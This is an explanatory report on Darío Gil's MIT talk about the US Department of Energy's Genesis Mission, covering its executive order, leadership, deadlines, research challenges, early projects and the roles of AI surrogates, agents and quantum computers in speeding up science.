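# Darío Gil at MIT on the Genesis Mission and AI in science

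## What did Darío Gil say at MIT?

The Genesis Mission is a United States government programme that aims to speed up scientific research with artificial intelligence (AI) and advanced computing. President Donald Trump created it by executive order on 24 November 2025 and assigned it to the Department of Energy (DOE), where Darío Gil, the Under Secretary for Science, directs it. On 29 October 2026 Gil discussed the mission at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), where he had earned two degrees. He said a "computing revolution" will change how people do science. He also talked about where AI could shorten the work, who should build it and what young scientists ought to learn.

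### The mission and its director

The Department of Energy (DOE) funds much of the country's physical science and owns the 17 national laboratories, large research centres that hold many of the country's biggest scientific instruments and supercomputers. Gil's office is the largest federal sponsor of basic research in the physical sciences, according to his official DOE biography, *Darío Gil*. The office's programmes range from fusion and particle physics to biology and advanced computing.

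Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*, describes the mission as a DOE-led effort to use AI to double scientific productivity within a decade. Productivity here means the useful new knowledge or technology produced per unit of research effort or money, which is hard to measure. The DOE is building a shared system for this, the American Science and Security Platform, that connects supercomputers and AI models to scientific data and laboratory equipment. Gil (2025), in *Testimony of the Honorable Dr. Darío Gil*, told a House committee that the system would work in closed loops, from computing to the real world and back. For example, a model might propose a new material, a robotic laboratory would make and test it, and the result would go back into the model before its next proposal.

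Gil came to government from industry. He told his life story in a letter to staff that the Department of Energy (2025) issued on the day of the executive order. He came to California from Spain as an exchange student for the last year of high school, and stayed. After a master's degree (2000) and a doctorate (2003) at MIT, he spent 22 years at IBM, working on semiconductors, AI and quantum computers. Quantum computers calculate with the quantum states of matter and could in principle solve some problems that ordinary computers cannot. In May 2016 his team became the first to put a quantum computer online for outsiders to use. He rose to run IBM Research, one of the largest corporate laboratories in the world, and chaired the National Science Board, which oversees the National Science Foundation.

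Trump announced Gil's appointment in January 2025, but the nomination stalled in the Senate for months. McKenzie (2025), in *Senate Confirms Slate of Stalled Science Nominees*, reports that senators confirmed him that September by 51 votes to 47, along party lines. The vote is weak evidence of what senators thought of Gil, because Republicans had just changed the rules to approve nominees in blocs, and this bloc held nearly 50 people. A coalition of energy-science groups had written to Senate leaders asking them to prioritize his confirmation.

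### The occasion and the record of it

Gil spoke at the 2026 Nano Summit, the flagship conference of MIT.nano, the university's shared nanotechnology facility. The programme, MIT.nano's *2026 Nano Summit* (2026), lists him as the afternoon keynote speaker, with a 45-minute slot starting at 2:25 pm. The keynote was a conversation with Anantha Chandrakasan, MIT's provost.

Chandrakasan, who put the questions to Gil, knows him well. The two chaired MIT and IBM's joint AI laboratory together when it opened, according to an MIT profile of Chandrakasan. The MIT-IBM Computing Research Lab's *Who we are* lists him as still a chair of the partnership in its present form. MIT, which wrote up Gil's answers, benefits from the Genesis programme. The DOE picked 15 projects with MIT researchers for funding, according to MIT News' *MIT projects selected for funding under US Department of Energy's Genesis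 Mission* (2026).

That write-up is the main public record. DiCristofaro (2026), in *At MIT, Darío Gil … says, "we are in the middle of a computing revolution"*, covered the event for MIT News on 30 November, a month after it happened. DiCristofaro works for MIT.nano, the host, and chose which of Gil's remarks to quote. MIT.nano does not seem to have released a recording or a transcript. In late November its page for the summit still linked only to videos from 2025. There is no particular reason to doubt the quotations, but only people who were in the room can check what came before or after them, and Gil may have discussed subjects the article leaves out. Zhang, who writes for the science-policy news service of the American Institute of Physics (AIP), interviewed Gil for an article that came out ten days before MIT's and raised reports that his office is diverting research funds to Genesis,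 which Gil disputed.

### What he claimed

In the line that became MIT's headline, Gil said that computing is changing fast and predicted that this will transform the practice of science and engineering in the United States and the world. Few people would dispute that computing is changing fast. The prediction is much harder to assess, because a lot of research time goes into work that faster computing does not directly speed up, such as building reactors or recruiting patients.

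Gil said the change would take a partnership of government, industry, philanthropy, universities and the states. "We've got to do it, from the beginning, together, collaboratively," DiCristofaro quotes him as saying. In his letter to staff, Gil wrote that the federal government ran the original Manhattan Project alone and in secret, and that this approach no longer fits because the private sector now carries out about two thirds of the country's research and development, which totals roughly $1 trillion a year. Supercomputers costing billions used to impress people at the DOE, but companies now build AI supercomputers for tens of billions. Gil put planned American spending on computing and data centres at more than $2 trillion over five years.

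It is less clear how so many partners would make decisions. While still at IBM, Gil pointed out that it was already hard to coordinate federal agencies with one another, and asked who would sit at the table once companies, universities, philanthropies and states joined them (Galvin, 2025, *The currency of power is increasingly becoming science and technology*). The DOE has since brought some of these partners together. In February, the agenda of its *DOE Genesis Mission University/Science Philanthropy Summit* (Department of Energy, 2026) scheduled a 35-minute question session between Gil and the universities and philanthropies. "From the beginning" also needs a small qualification, because Gil said in March that the DOE would open its new system to the national laboratories first and to other agencies and universities afterwards, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology.

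Gil named four areas where AI could produce results sooner: fusion, the power grid, biology and drug discovery. He returns most often to fusion, the process that powers the sun. In *Testimony of Dr. Darío Gil* (2025), he told senators at his nomination hearing that AI and supercomputers together could "shave decades off" its development. He envisioned researchers using a computer model of the whole system to decide what to try next. A year later, Axios' *What's next for the Genesis Mission* (2026) reported that he was aiming for commercially viable fusion plants in the 2030s. He also included the grid in his list for the House committee in December 2025, under the heading "Energy Dominance".

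In all four areas, "shorten the path" could mean cutting the time researchers need to find a promising design or molecule, or cutting the time until a plant delivers power or a patient gets a drug. Delivering the power or drug also takes construction, testing and regulatory approval, so finding a design or molecule sooner does not guarantee that it will reach use much sooner.

Gil also argued for open models and shared datasets. An AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called weights, which its developers set by training it on data. Many companies keep the weights of their best models to themselves and sell access. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, inspect and modify them, and run the model on their own machines. A fully open-source model also comes with its code and training data. A laboratory can adapt either kind of open model to its own measurements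 without handing them to a supplier, and can keep using the same version throughout an experiment.

Releasing a model's weights also carries risks. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) covers a joint statement by 32 companies and industry bodies, including Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI, that urged the government to support open weights. Even they conceded "real and distinct risks". Developers lose control of the weights once they are released, and modified versions are difficult to trace or reverse. The signatories still argued against a ban, partly because people defending computer networks need models as capable as the attackers'.

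Alongside his case for openness, Gil said he wants the national laboratories and universities to have the equipment to push forward a frontier that is now "being created elsewhere", by which he presumably meant at the AI companies. This is a frank statement from the head of the programme, and it fits the spending figures in his letter. The DOE already depends on these companies for some of its most sensitive work. In his House testimony, Gil cited as an exemplary partnership an arrangement in which OpenAI had installed one of its most powerful models inside the department's classified networks. Open models would give laboratories and universities something to build on without such an agreement, but they would not by themselves supply the computers or the people.

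On education, Gil said that the next generation needs training in both a science and AI. He had explained why a few months earlier in *Darío Gil*, an interview with Nuwer (2026) for *Scientific American*. Asked for advice to early-career scientists, he told them to ignore the AI luminaries who predict that their expertise will become obsolete. In his view, deep knowledge of a field gives direction and rigour to even the most powerful tools. Whether he is right depends on how the tools develop, and the only evidence he offered was that hard problems are not about to run out. AIP's earlier coverage of the mission in Congress includes a similar call for more students with expertise in both the physical sciences and computing, and for rotations through the national laboratories.

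### How old is the "computing revolution"?

Gil has been making some version of this argument since at least 2019. In *The Future of Computing*, Gil and Green (2019) wrote that computing would come to rely on "bits + neurons + qubits", meaning ordinary digital processing, neural networks (the kind of software behind today's AI) and quantum computers. For decades chipmakers had doubled performance or halved cost roughly every two years. Gil and Green argued that this pace was slowing, so further gains would have to come from combining different kinds of machine. They expected faster scientific discovery to be one of the benefits, though they thought AI was still far from general intelligence.

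Gil used the slogan again with Galvin, adding that computing would change more in the next five years than it had in the last 40 or 50. He repeated it at his nomination hearing in April 2025, but by then he gave AI the central place, telling the senators that it was the core of "our current revolution in computing". When the Genesis Mission was created seven months later, he wrote in the letter to staff that the revolution was "undeniable" and would transform how people practise science and technology. He said that high-performance computing, AI and quantum computing would drive it together. These were the same three strands as before, with the DOE's supercomputers replacing plain bits.

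When Nuwer asked about the state of American science in a June 2026 interview, Gil replied that "we are in the midst of a computing revolution" that is certain to transform science and engineering in the United States and around the world. He said more or less the same sentence at MIT in October, with "middle" in place of "midst". Other parts of the interview are older still. He compared AI and quantum computers to the telescope and the microscope in nearly the same words he had used before the House committee, and his remarks on the trillion-dollar research economy come almost unaltered from the letter. The MIT line was a standing part of his speeches by October, so it should not be read as a judgement on the AI results of autumn 2026.

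The argument around the phrase did change. In the letter, Gil was rallying employees. He wrote about a race with China that the country "must and will win", invoked the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme, and set deadlines for doubling the productivity and impact of research, with ten years for American research as a whole and five for the national laboratories. In the magazine interview, he mentioned neither China nor a deadline, and instead gave examples such as robotic laboratories and AI models that stand in for slow simulations. The difference in audience may fully explain the change.

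His best example was AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Gil told Nuwer that scientists took about 50 years to work out some 200,000 protein structures by experiment, and that AI systems trained on those results raised the number to more than 200 million within a few years. The new structures are predictions, so a biologist who relies on one may still need to check it. The example strongly supports his case for shared datasets, because the public collection of structures that made AlphaFold possible began partly at Brookhaven, one of the DOE's laboratories. It also shows what he meant by "elsewhere", since a company built the model years before the Genesis Mission existed.

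The call for open models seems to be the newest part of what Gil said at MIT. He did not make it in the letter, the magazine interview or his testimony to either chamber of Congress, although he had long been sympathetic to the idea. His Department of Energy biography credits him with creating the AI Alliance, a group that IBM and Meta launched in 2023 to promote open AI. At MIT he still described the transformation of research as something in the future. He had written in November 2025 that the revolution had already reached every national laboratory, but that the transformation of research itself was "going to" happen. He used the same words at MIT eleven months later, when nearly a fifth of the five years he had given the laboratories had passed.

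## What must the Genesis Mission do, and how far has it got?

The executive order that created the Genesis Mission consists mostly of instructions to officials, some with deadlines. The last deadline of the first year was 24 November 2026, less than four weeks after Gil's talk at MIT. By then the DOE had listed the research problems it wants to solve, picked nearly 300 projects and switched on a new supercomputer. It had far fewer scientific results, which is unsurprising because it had selected most of the projects only four months earlier.

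### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written directive from the president to officials of the executive branch, according to *Launching the Genesis Mission*, an entry in Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American politics. A president can use one to tell departments what to work on first and to make them share computers and data they already own. An order cannot override a law, and only Congress can give departments more money. The next president could end the Genesis Mission by signing another order, whereas Congress would have to repeal a programme written into law.

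The order, printed in the Federal Register as *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), contains no budget. Seven passages make a task or programme subject to funding from Congress. A closing clause rules out any right to enforce the order in court, so a university that was counting on the new system cannot sue if the DOE misses a deadline, although the White House can complain and Congress can ask questions.

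The DOE itself set the goal of doubling research productivity, so it could revise that goal without a new order. The order doesn't mention doubling, and its closest phrase is a promise to "multiply the return on taxpayer investment" in research and development.

Agencies can still do a lot by redirecting money they already have. The National Science Foundation (NSF) told researchers that it would take proposals related to Genesis through its existing programmes, according to UIDP, an association of universities and companies. This requires no new law, but it makes the mission's size hard to judge, because some of the research that agencies now count as part of Genesis might have gone ahead anyway.

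### Who is in charge?

The order divides the leadership between two people. Energy Secretary Chris Wright must carry out the mission within the DOE, which includes drawing up the list of challenges and building the American Science and Security Platform. He may delegate daily operations to a senior political appointee. He chose Gil to lead the mission, according to the DOE's launch statement on the website of NETL, a national laboratory. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser and director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, provides "general leadership". He must bring in other agencies, help them coordinate their data and funding, and set up fellowships and internships. Agencies that join must use the platform for research on the challenges, as far as the law, their budgets and their own missions allow.

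Official accounts differ on who leads the mission. The White House's press release of 22 July, *Trump Administration Announces More Than $5 Billion for the Genesis Mission* (2026), describes it as "led by the White House". NASA, which announced its own participation that summer, wrote that Kratsios's office leads it. The DOE wrote in its first-anniversary fact sheet, *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026), that it leads the mission itself, in coordination with the science adviser.

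The order gives some support to each version. The difference matters because Gil can steer research at the DOE but has no authority over NASA or the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. A challenge that needs several agencies therefore depends on Kratsios or on the agencies' willingness to cooperate.

In testimony that the House Science Committee (2026) published, Kratsios called the mission "the central hub for the entire Federal government" in using AI for science. The White House counted more than 15 participating agencies in July, and the DOE counted 20 in November. But agencies can participate in different ways. NASA wrote in July that it was still exploring how its missions, data and expertise could help. In a post that Nvidia published on 2 December, Gil said that 15 agencies would bring their own funding and research communities to the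 shared platform next year (EconoTimes, *Nvidia says Genesis Mission has launched hundreds of projects*, 2026). Many of the 20 agencies, then, still seem to have their main contribution to make.

### The deadlines

The order sets its deadlines in days from the date of signing. Wright is responsible for all of the duties below.

| Due date | What the DOE had to do |
|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 | Send the science adviser a list of at least 20 challenges |
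| 22 February 2026 | Identify the computers, data storage and networks available to the mission |
| 24 March 2026 | Choose the first datasets and AI models, and plan how to add data from outside the DOE |
| 22 July 2026 | Review which robotic laboratories and production sites could run experiments under the direction of AI |
| 21 August 2026 | Try to demonstrate a first working version of the platform on at least one challenge |
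| 24 November 2026 | Report to the president on progress, and again every year |

The list of challenges is the easiest to check. The DOE published it on 12 February in *Energy Department Announces 26 Genesis Mission Science and Technology Challenges* (2026). Zhang (2026), in *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission*, had written that the list would come out soon, and added an update that afternoon to say that it had. The list came out 20 days after the deadline for sending it to Kratsios, who then had 30 days to review it. The DOE could therefore have met the January deadline and published the list during the review, though the public dates don't prove that it did.

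Kratsios was also supposed to work with other agencies on a longer list, which would serve as the mission's initial set of challenges. The White House announced the additional challenges on 22 July. If the order's 30 days apply to the finished list, it came about five months late, but they may apply only to the review and the start of the work with other agencies.

The duties that follow are much harder to check from outside, because the order does not require the Department of Energy (DOE) to publish its inventory, its data plan or its review of robotic laboratories. It could have completed all three on time without announcing it. The DOE's slide presentation *The Genesis Mission Has Launched!* (2026), dated 27 March, reported "efforts" on infrastructure, data, models and partnerships. The DOE was due to have chosen its first data and models three days earlier. The slide is evidence that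 work was under way, but not that it was finished.

The August duty is weak, since the DOE only had to "seek to demonstrate" a working platform, and only if it had the money. Some of the platform appears to work. Los Alamos National Laboratory has built a set of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools such as software or laboratory equipment. These agents plan research, write and run code, and search the scientific literature. The DOE reports on its web page about the challenges that a version of this system, called URSA, is now part of the platform and that researchers are using it on the challenges. If so, the DOE has something close to what the order called for. It doesn't say on the page when this began, or present it as the official demonstration.

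The annual report goes to the president through Kratsios and the White House budget office. The DOE published a fact sheet on the day the report was due, but it is a publicity document and doesn't replace the report. The order requires the report to cover "measurable scientific advances, publications, and prototype technologies" and any further powers the DOE thinks it needs. Those parts would be the most useful for judging the mission.

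### Challenges, platform and workforce

The Department of Energy now describes the mission as having three pillars. The National Science and Technology Challenges direct research towards particular problems, the platform provides the computers and data, and a workforce programme trains people to use them. The department says it is helping to prepare 100,000 science and technology professionals over the next decade. The order calls for fellowships, internships and apprenticeships but sets no number or date. Training was not a pillar in the March slides, which listed infrastructure, data, models and partnerships.

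In the interview that Zhang published in November, Gil set out his vision for an "Internet of Science". The name presumably refers to connecting laboratories, instruments, computers and datasets that now operate separately, much as the internet connected separate computer networks. That would fit his plan to bring other agencies' researchers onto the platform. But the platform would be less open than the internet, because the order requires the DOE to vet everyone who wants to use it.

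The challenges are the most concrete pillar so far. The Department of Energy's first list, *Genesis Mission National Science and Technology Challenges*, describes each problem in up to a page and explains what AI might contribute, why the DOE is the right organisation to tackle it and what the country would gain. The list covers all six fields that the order required, including biotechnology, critical materials and nuclear energy. Judging by their titles, roughly a third of the 26 challenges concern nuclear weapons and nuclear security. This reflects the DOE's other main job, looking after the country's nuclear arsenal.

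Some of the entries have numerical targets. The challenge on nuclear power is to use AI in designing, licensing, building and running reactors, so that projects take half as long and operating costs fall by more than 50%. For the electricity grid, the DOE wants planners and operators to make decisions 20 to 100 times faster, and wants the cost and reliability of electricity to improve by at least 10%. The second target is much lower, and the DOE seems to have allowed for the fact that someone still has to build the power line even if a grid operator finishes a study 100 times sooner.

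The same thing happens with reactors. Idaho National Laboratory leads Prometheus, a project with 32 partners that aims to make design and licensing ten times faster and manufacturing three times faster. The DOE expects this to help the industry halve the time it takes to deploy a reactor.

Other challenges are harder to score. The fusion challenge has no numerical target. Its goal is a shared computing platform with "digital twins", computer replicas of real machines, so that researchers can test designs in simulation before building them. In fundamental physics, the goal is AI that can learn from particle collisions, nuclear decays and sky surveys together, and then propose extensions to existing theory. It is hard to say what would count as completing this. Another challenge is to turn eight decades of nuclear test records, many of them on paper or in photographs, into searchable data.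 This is a big job but an ordinary one, and it should be fairly easy to tell how much of it the DOE has done.

### How 26 challenges became 33

The list of challenges grew when other agencies joined. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, reports that some of the additions are subsets of earlier challenges and others are new. Its examples include using AI agents to design weapons components faster and to search decades of space data.

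The list may have changed more than the count of 33 suggests. The expanded list, the Department of Energy's *Genesis Mission*, includes "Accelerating Experimental, Design, Production, and Nuclear Deterrence Outcomes", which, judging by its title, seems to merge at least two entries from the first list, one on experiments at nuclear research facilities and one on the design and production of weapons. If the DOE did combine some of the old challenges, more than seven of the 33 are new.

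Medicine gained the most. The first list had no challenge devoted to finding drugs, and its biotechnology challenge was mainly about fuels, chemicals and other products made with living organisms. The Department of Health and Human Services now leads work on the causes of chronic disease, on childhood cancer and on faster drug discovery, according to GovConWire, a news site for government contractors. Drug discovery, one of the four areas Gil named at MIT, had therefore been on the list for only about three months when he spoke.

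The additions also brought other agencies into the work. The Department of Transportation shares a grid challenge with the DOE, and six agencies are working together to detect biological threats and trace their origin. NASA has offered access to more than 150 petabytes (150 million gigabytes) of data from its missions, according to UIDP. That could be worth as much as a grant to a programme that wants to train AI on scientific data, depending on how much of the data is in a form that a model can use.

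### One year on

In March 2026 the Department of Energy (DOE) invited researchers to propose projects on 21 of the challenges, and it received more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks. On 22 July it announced that it had selected nearly 300 projects, in *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026). On 8 October it added 18 more, for a total of 297, in *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). The July batch must therefore have been closer to 280, unless some projects dropped out in between. The DOE has lately begun to write "Super Intelligence", or SI, where it used to write AI, but it does not mean AI that surpasses humans in everything.

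For the anniversary, the Department of Energy (DOE) reported 297 research projects at 369 institutions, 33 challenges and 20 participating federal agencies. It also reported that Lux, its first supercomputer for the mission, had come online in less than a year. The DOE is describing its own programme, but there is no obvious reason to doubt its figures, and they show a lot of organising for a programme that began with no budget of its own. However, they all measure what the DOE has set up, so a project is counted once the DOE selects it, whether or not it discovers anything.

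The DOE's web page on the challenges describes some of the work itself, including five efforts at the national laboratories and four newly selected projects. MALA, software from Sandia National Laboratories and a partner institute, has the strongest results. It predicts how electrons behave in a material. Physicists normally calculate this with density functional theory, which becomes impractical beyond a few hundred atoms. MALA has handled more than 100,000 atoms, and with 2,000 atoms it ran over 5,000 times faster than the standard method.

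That result is impressive, but the Genesis Mission did not produce it. MALA won an industry award in 2023, two years before Trump signed the order. The DOE plans to add the software to the platform, which would be a benefit because more researchers could use it, though it would not be a discovery.

Pacific Northwest National Laboratory has a better claim to a new finding. Its researchers built a system in which AI agents plan a chemical separation, learn from the result and choose the next attempt. They have used it to recover magnesium from the salty water that comes up with oil and gas, and rare earth elements from magnets. The DOE says the method can cut the search for a good separation process from months or years to days. It describes the yields as high but gives no figures. It also gives no dates, so it is unclear how much of this work happened under the mission. The DOE is even vaguer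 about URSA. Los Alamos has used it to look for new materials and to design fuel capsules for fusion experiments, but the DOE does not name a material or capsule that resulted.

In another example, Ian Buck, a vice president at Nvidia, said in the December post that a project with Argonne National Laboratory had cut a job involving materials simulations, data collection and reporting from weeks to days. Nvidia is not a neutral source, since it sells the chips that this kind of work runs on and takes part in more than 170 of the mission's projects. Buck's comparison also covers only how long the job took, not what the scientists learned from doing it faster.

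The four newly selected projects on the DOE's page have plans but no results yet. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory wants to learn why a protein binds to one metal and not another, so that it can design proteins that extract rare earths from a mixture. Princeton Plasma Physics Laboratory is developing an AI operator for gyrotrons, the devices that heat the fuel in some fusion machines. Brookhaven National Laboratory and the quantum technology company Infleqtion have the most specific targets. They are working on a sensor that uses very cold atoms and now takes experts hours to calibrate. They aim to cut that time to minutes and at least double the sensor's signal-to-noise ratio. The DOE has published these targets, so outsiders will be able to check whether the project meets them.

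## How are AI, supercomputers and quantum computers meant to speed up research?

Gil's "computing revolution" relies on a closed loop, which he described to the House committee. A supercomputer simulates a system, such as a power grid or a fusion reactor, many times. An AI model learns from the results and predicts new ones much faster. An AI agent uses the predictions to decide what to try next, and a robotic laboratory or automated instrument tries it. The result goes back into the data for another round. Researchers were already using all of these steps before the Genesis Mission began, but mostly separately. The DOE wants to connect them. By late 2026 it seems to have built some of the connections, but not yet a loop that runs by itself across the laboratories.

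### Running the simulations

A simulation calculates what a real system would do. For a power grid, engineers enter how much electricity each power station supplies and each town uses, and the computer works out the flow along every line and whether any line would be overloaded. For fusion, where the fuel is a very hot, electrically charged gas called plasma, the computer can divide the plasma into small cells and work out how each one affects its neighbours. It then repeats the calculation for the next tiny fraction of a second.

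A single power flow calculation, as engineers call the grid version, is quick, but planners need billions of them. Power Magazine's *The Genesis Mission* summarizes a podcast interview in which Gil gave the example of Texas, where a new project could connect to the transmission grid at more than 1,000 places. For each place, planners want to test 4,000 contingencies, such as the failure of a line, at five-minute intervals through ten 24-hour patterns of demand. A day has 288 five-minute intervals, so the total is 1,000 × 4,000 × 10 × 288, or about 11.5 billion calculations. Gil put the total at roughly 10 billion and said the calculations would take 20 years by conventional methods.

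In fusion research, a single detailed simulation can take days, weeks or even months, so researchers can't run many.

### Training a fast substitute

A surrogate model is an AI model that stands in for a slow simulation. To train one, researchers give a neural network the inputs to a finished simulation and compare its prediction with the simulated result. They adjust the network's weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeat this many times across all the finished runs. The trained network is fast because it computes a prediction from the inputs with a fixed amount of fairly simple arithmetic instead of solving the simulation's equations.

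Gil said surrogates can make predictions thousands to tens of thousands of times faster than the original fusion simulations. Brookhaven National Laboratory is building one for the grid, called GridFM. Its developers expect it to be 100 times faster and to cut the 20 years in Texas to two months.

Building the surrogate also takes computing. Gil didn't say how much, but assumed numbers can give a rough illustration. If 10 billion calculations take 20 years, each takes about 0.06 seconds. Suppose GridFM needs 10 million of them as training examples. Generating those would take about a week, or 0.1% of the 20 years. If training the network takes the same amount of computing again, the surrogate would need as much computing as 20 million ordinary calculations before it could make useful predictions.

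Each prediction takes 1% of the computing time of an ordinary calculation, a saving of 99%. The surrogate therefore makes up for the time spent preparing it after 20 million ÷ 0.99, or about 20.2 million predictions. The planners in Texas need about 500 times that many, which would take about 88 days with the surrogate, including two weeks of preparation.

In general, the break-even point is (N + T) ÷ (1 − 1/s), where N is the number of training runs, T is the computation needed to train the network, measured in ordinary runs, and s is how many times faster the surrogate is. When s is large, the denominator is close to 1, so the break-even point depends almost entirely on the computation needed to make the surrogate, and hardly at all on its speed.

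This matters a lot in fusion. If a simulation takes a day and a surrogate that is 10,000 times faster needs 1,000 training runs, a team comparing 500 designs would do better to simulate them all directly. A team comparing 10,000 designs would need 1,000 days of computing for the training runs and one day for the predictions, against 10,000 days without the surrogate. These figures leave out the computing needed to train the network. The surrogate cuts the second team's total computing by a factor of about ten, even though each prediction is 10,000 times faster. The gain grows if many teams reuse the same surrogate, which is a good argument for a shared platform.

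In its anniversary fact sheet, the Department of Energy set a more ambitious aim for the grid. It plans for GridFM 2.0, a newly selected project, to simulate up to 1 billion scenarios in 24 hours, though this speed is not a measured result. At that rate, the Texas study would take about ten days if one scenario is the same as one of Gil's calculations.

### When the surrogate is wrong

A surrogate is reliable only for cases that resemble its training runs. It can fill the gaps between known examples well, but outside them nothing in its training ties its predictions to the physics. For example, if all the training runs describe Texas with today's pattern of demand, they include no cases of a huge new data centre drawing power at one point on the grid. The surrogate may then predict a safe flow on a line that would overload, and it usually gives no warning when its predictions are wrong.

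Searching for the best design makes the problem worse. When a team ranks a million candidates by predicted performance, the top of the list will contain some good designs and others whose performance the surrogate overestimates. Unusual designs are especially likely to be overestimated, because they are furthest from the training data.

To check a surrogate, researchers can hold back some simulations during training and see how well it predicts them, although this only tests cases similar to the ones it learned from. They can also train several networks on the same simulations and distrust any prediction on which the networks disagree. For some physical laws, checking that a prediction obeys them takes little computation. On a power grid, for example, the power arriving at each junction has to equal the power leaving it.

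The most dependable way to check a surrogate is to run the original simulation on the cases that matter, such as the best designs or the lines closest to overloading, and add the results to the training data. If the surrogate is 100 times faster than the simulation, rerunning 1% of the cases takes as long as making all the predictions, so this check would add another 73 days to the Texas study. The original simulation may also be wrong about the real world, and researchers can only find that out by taking measurements.

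### Agents and autonomous laboratories

The mission's designers want AI agents to run the rest of the loop. In *A National Security AI Platform*, a set of slides from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, Bremer (2026) describes one agent that proposes a hypothesis and others that set up simulations, design experiments, run a "self-driving" laboratory or analyse the results. A planning agent assembles the team and adjusts the plan as conditions change. The agents rely on large language models with access to tools, so an agent can write the input file for a simulation, start the run and read the output.

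The DOE has also begun to publish instructions for such agents. Its *Transformational AI and Data* describes "Genesis Skills", a collection written for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Each skill contains expert knowledge of a kind of research and explains how to access the relevant data.

Choosing the next test well can save a lot of laboratory time. Say a team wants an alloy that stays strong at high temperatures, and a surrogate has predicted the strength of 100,000 recipes. The agent could pick the recipe with the highest prediction, or one whose prediction is very uncertain, because testing the uncertain one would improve later predictions more. Good methods balance the two, because a team can get stuck with a mediocre family of alloys if it tests only the highest predictions, and may spend many tests on bad alloys if it tests only the uncertain ones.

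An autonomous laboratory then makes and measures the sample, with robots doing the mixing, heating and measuring.

Large instruments can work in a similar way. The Advanced Light Source at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (Berkeley Lab) produces very bright X-rays for examining materials. It leads SYNAPS-I, a project that uses AI to process measurements from several such facilities. Lee reports on the facility's website that work that used to take researchers months now takes minutes. Inder Monga, who runs the DOE's research network, was a little more cautious in July, saying in ESnet's *Q&A* (2026) that SYNAPS-I "will" cut the analysis from months to nearly real time. If it does, researchers or an AI agent could see a result and change the measurement while the sample is still in the beam.

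Slow laboratory work still limits the gain. If each round of the loop takes a day of simulation and then a week of laboratory work, a surrogate that makes the simulation almost instant cuts the round from eight days to about seven.

Most of the autonomy comes later in Bremer's timetable. The goal for fiscal 2026, which ended in September, was a basic working version of the platform. Loops that steer themselves for days at a time are due in fiscal 2027, and agents would operate whole facilities in fiscal 2028. One of the later goals is "Expansion of scale", followed by the note "[better define this]", so some of the planning was still rough in February.

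### What could quantum computers add?

Quantum computing is one of the three parts of the revolution Gil describes, but nothing in the loop described so far needs a quantum computer. *Under Secretary Gil's Letter to the Community*, his November 2025 letter to staff, explains why he includes it. Because nature is quantum mechanical, he wrote, quantum computers will let scientists "calculate like nature does".

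The most promising uses are in chemistry and materials. Electrons in a molecule or a solid can influence one another so strongly that a computer can't treat them one at a time. An exact description has to cover every combination of their states. If each particle has two possible states, each added particle doubles the number of combinations. Fifty particles require about a million billion numbers, and 300 require more than there are atoms in the visible universe.

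Density functional theory, the standard method that MALA speeds up, avoids this by working with the overall density of the electrons. It works well for many materials but poorly for some of the most interesting ones, including certain catalysts and high-temperature superconductors. A surrogate trained on its results would reproduce its errors. A quantum computer stores information in quantum bits, or qubits, which can also be in combinations of states, so 50 qubits can represent 50 two-state particles. Quantum computers could in principle supply better training data for the materials that ordinary simulations get wrong.

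In his letter, Gil promises exponential speedups from quantum computers only for "certain critical problems". Each reading of a quantum computer's answer yields only a little information, so the machines are poorly suited to huge datasets, and they are unlikely to replace ordinary supercomputers for most simulations.

Errors are the main obstacle for quantum computers. Heat, stray fields and imperfect controls disturb qubits. If each operation works 99.9% of the time, a calculation with 1,000 operations finishes without an error about 37% of the time. With 10,000 operations, that happens about once in 22,000 attempts. Useful chemistry calculations may need many millions of operations.

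Quantum computers can compensate for unreliable qubits through error correction. The machine spreads the information of one reliable qubit across many unreliable ones, repeatedly checks them for signs of errors and corrects those it finds. A machine is fault-tolerant if it does this well enough to keep errors from building up through a long calculation.

Gil told Axios in March that he was aiming for quantum computers that are not prone to errors by 2028. This autumn, the DOE launched a competition to speed up development of the world's first fault-tolerant machine, so it evidently thought nobody had built one yet. *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026) reported a DOE effort on fault-tolerant machines on 8 October. In November, Oak Ridge, IBM and the chipmaker AMD launched a joint platform for designing error correction, according to Oak Ridge National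 Laboratory's *The Genesis Mission*.

These attempts give little indication of whether anyone will reach the target in the two years or so that remain. A first fault-tolerant machine might also be too small for the chemistry problems that justify building it, so Gil could meet his 2028 target without giving scientists a machine that is much use for research that year.

### The platform so far

The parts of the American Science and Security Platform that work today mostly help researchers log in, move files and start jobs on distant computers. The Department of Energy's *The Genesis Mission Platform* describes the platform more grandly, as "one of the most exquisite scientific instruments humans have ever built".

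The American Science Cloud is the foundation for open science. The DOE launched it in October 2025, a month before the executive order, to link the laboratories' computers, data and models. A partner project, the Transformational AI Models Consortium (ModCon), develops models, agents and data standards for researchers to use through the cloud.

American Science Cloud's *AmSC November Webinar Slides* set three early goals. Within three months, the team would demonstrate a single login for several supercomputing sites. Within six months, two or three research teams would run complete projects, from finding data to adapting a model. Within nine months, an early system of agents would find data and train a model by itself.

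By 18 May, users of the American Science Cloud (AmSC) could search a central register of data, transfer files, send jobs to three supercomputing centres and use companies' AI models through a gateway. Childers (2026) listed these functions for particle physicists in *Intro to AmSC for HEP* and noted that only people at DOE laboratories had access. According to AmSC's *Frequently Asked Questions*, access is now limited to teams with a Phase I award from the Genesis Mission, and they need separate approval to use the gateway.

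The American Science Cloud's service catalogue, *MAG*, also includes a register of models, tools for adapting them, and software that runs the same way at different laboratories. On its home page, the American Science Cloud still calls what the science teams are using "early prototypes".

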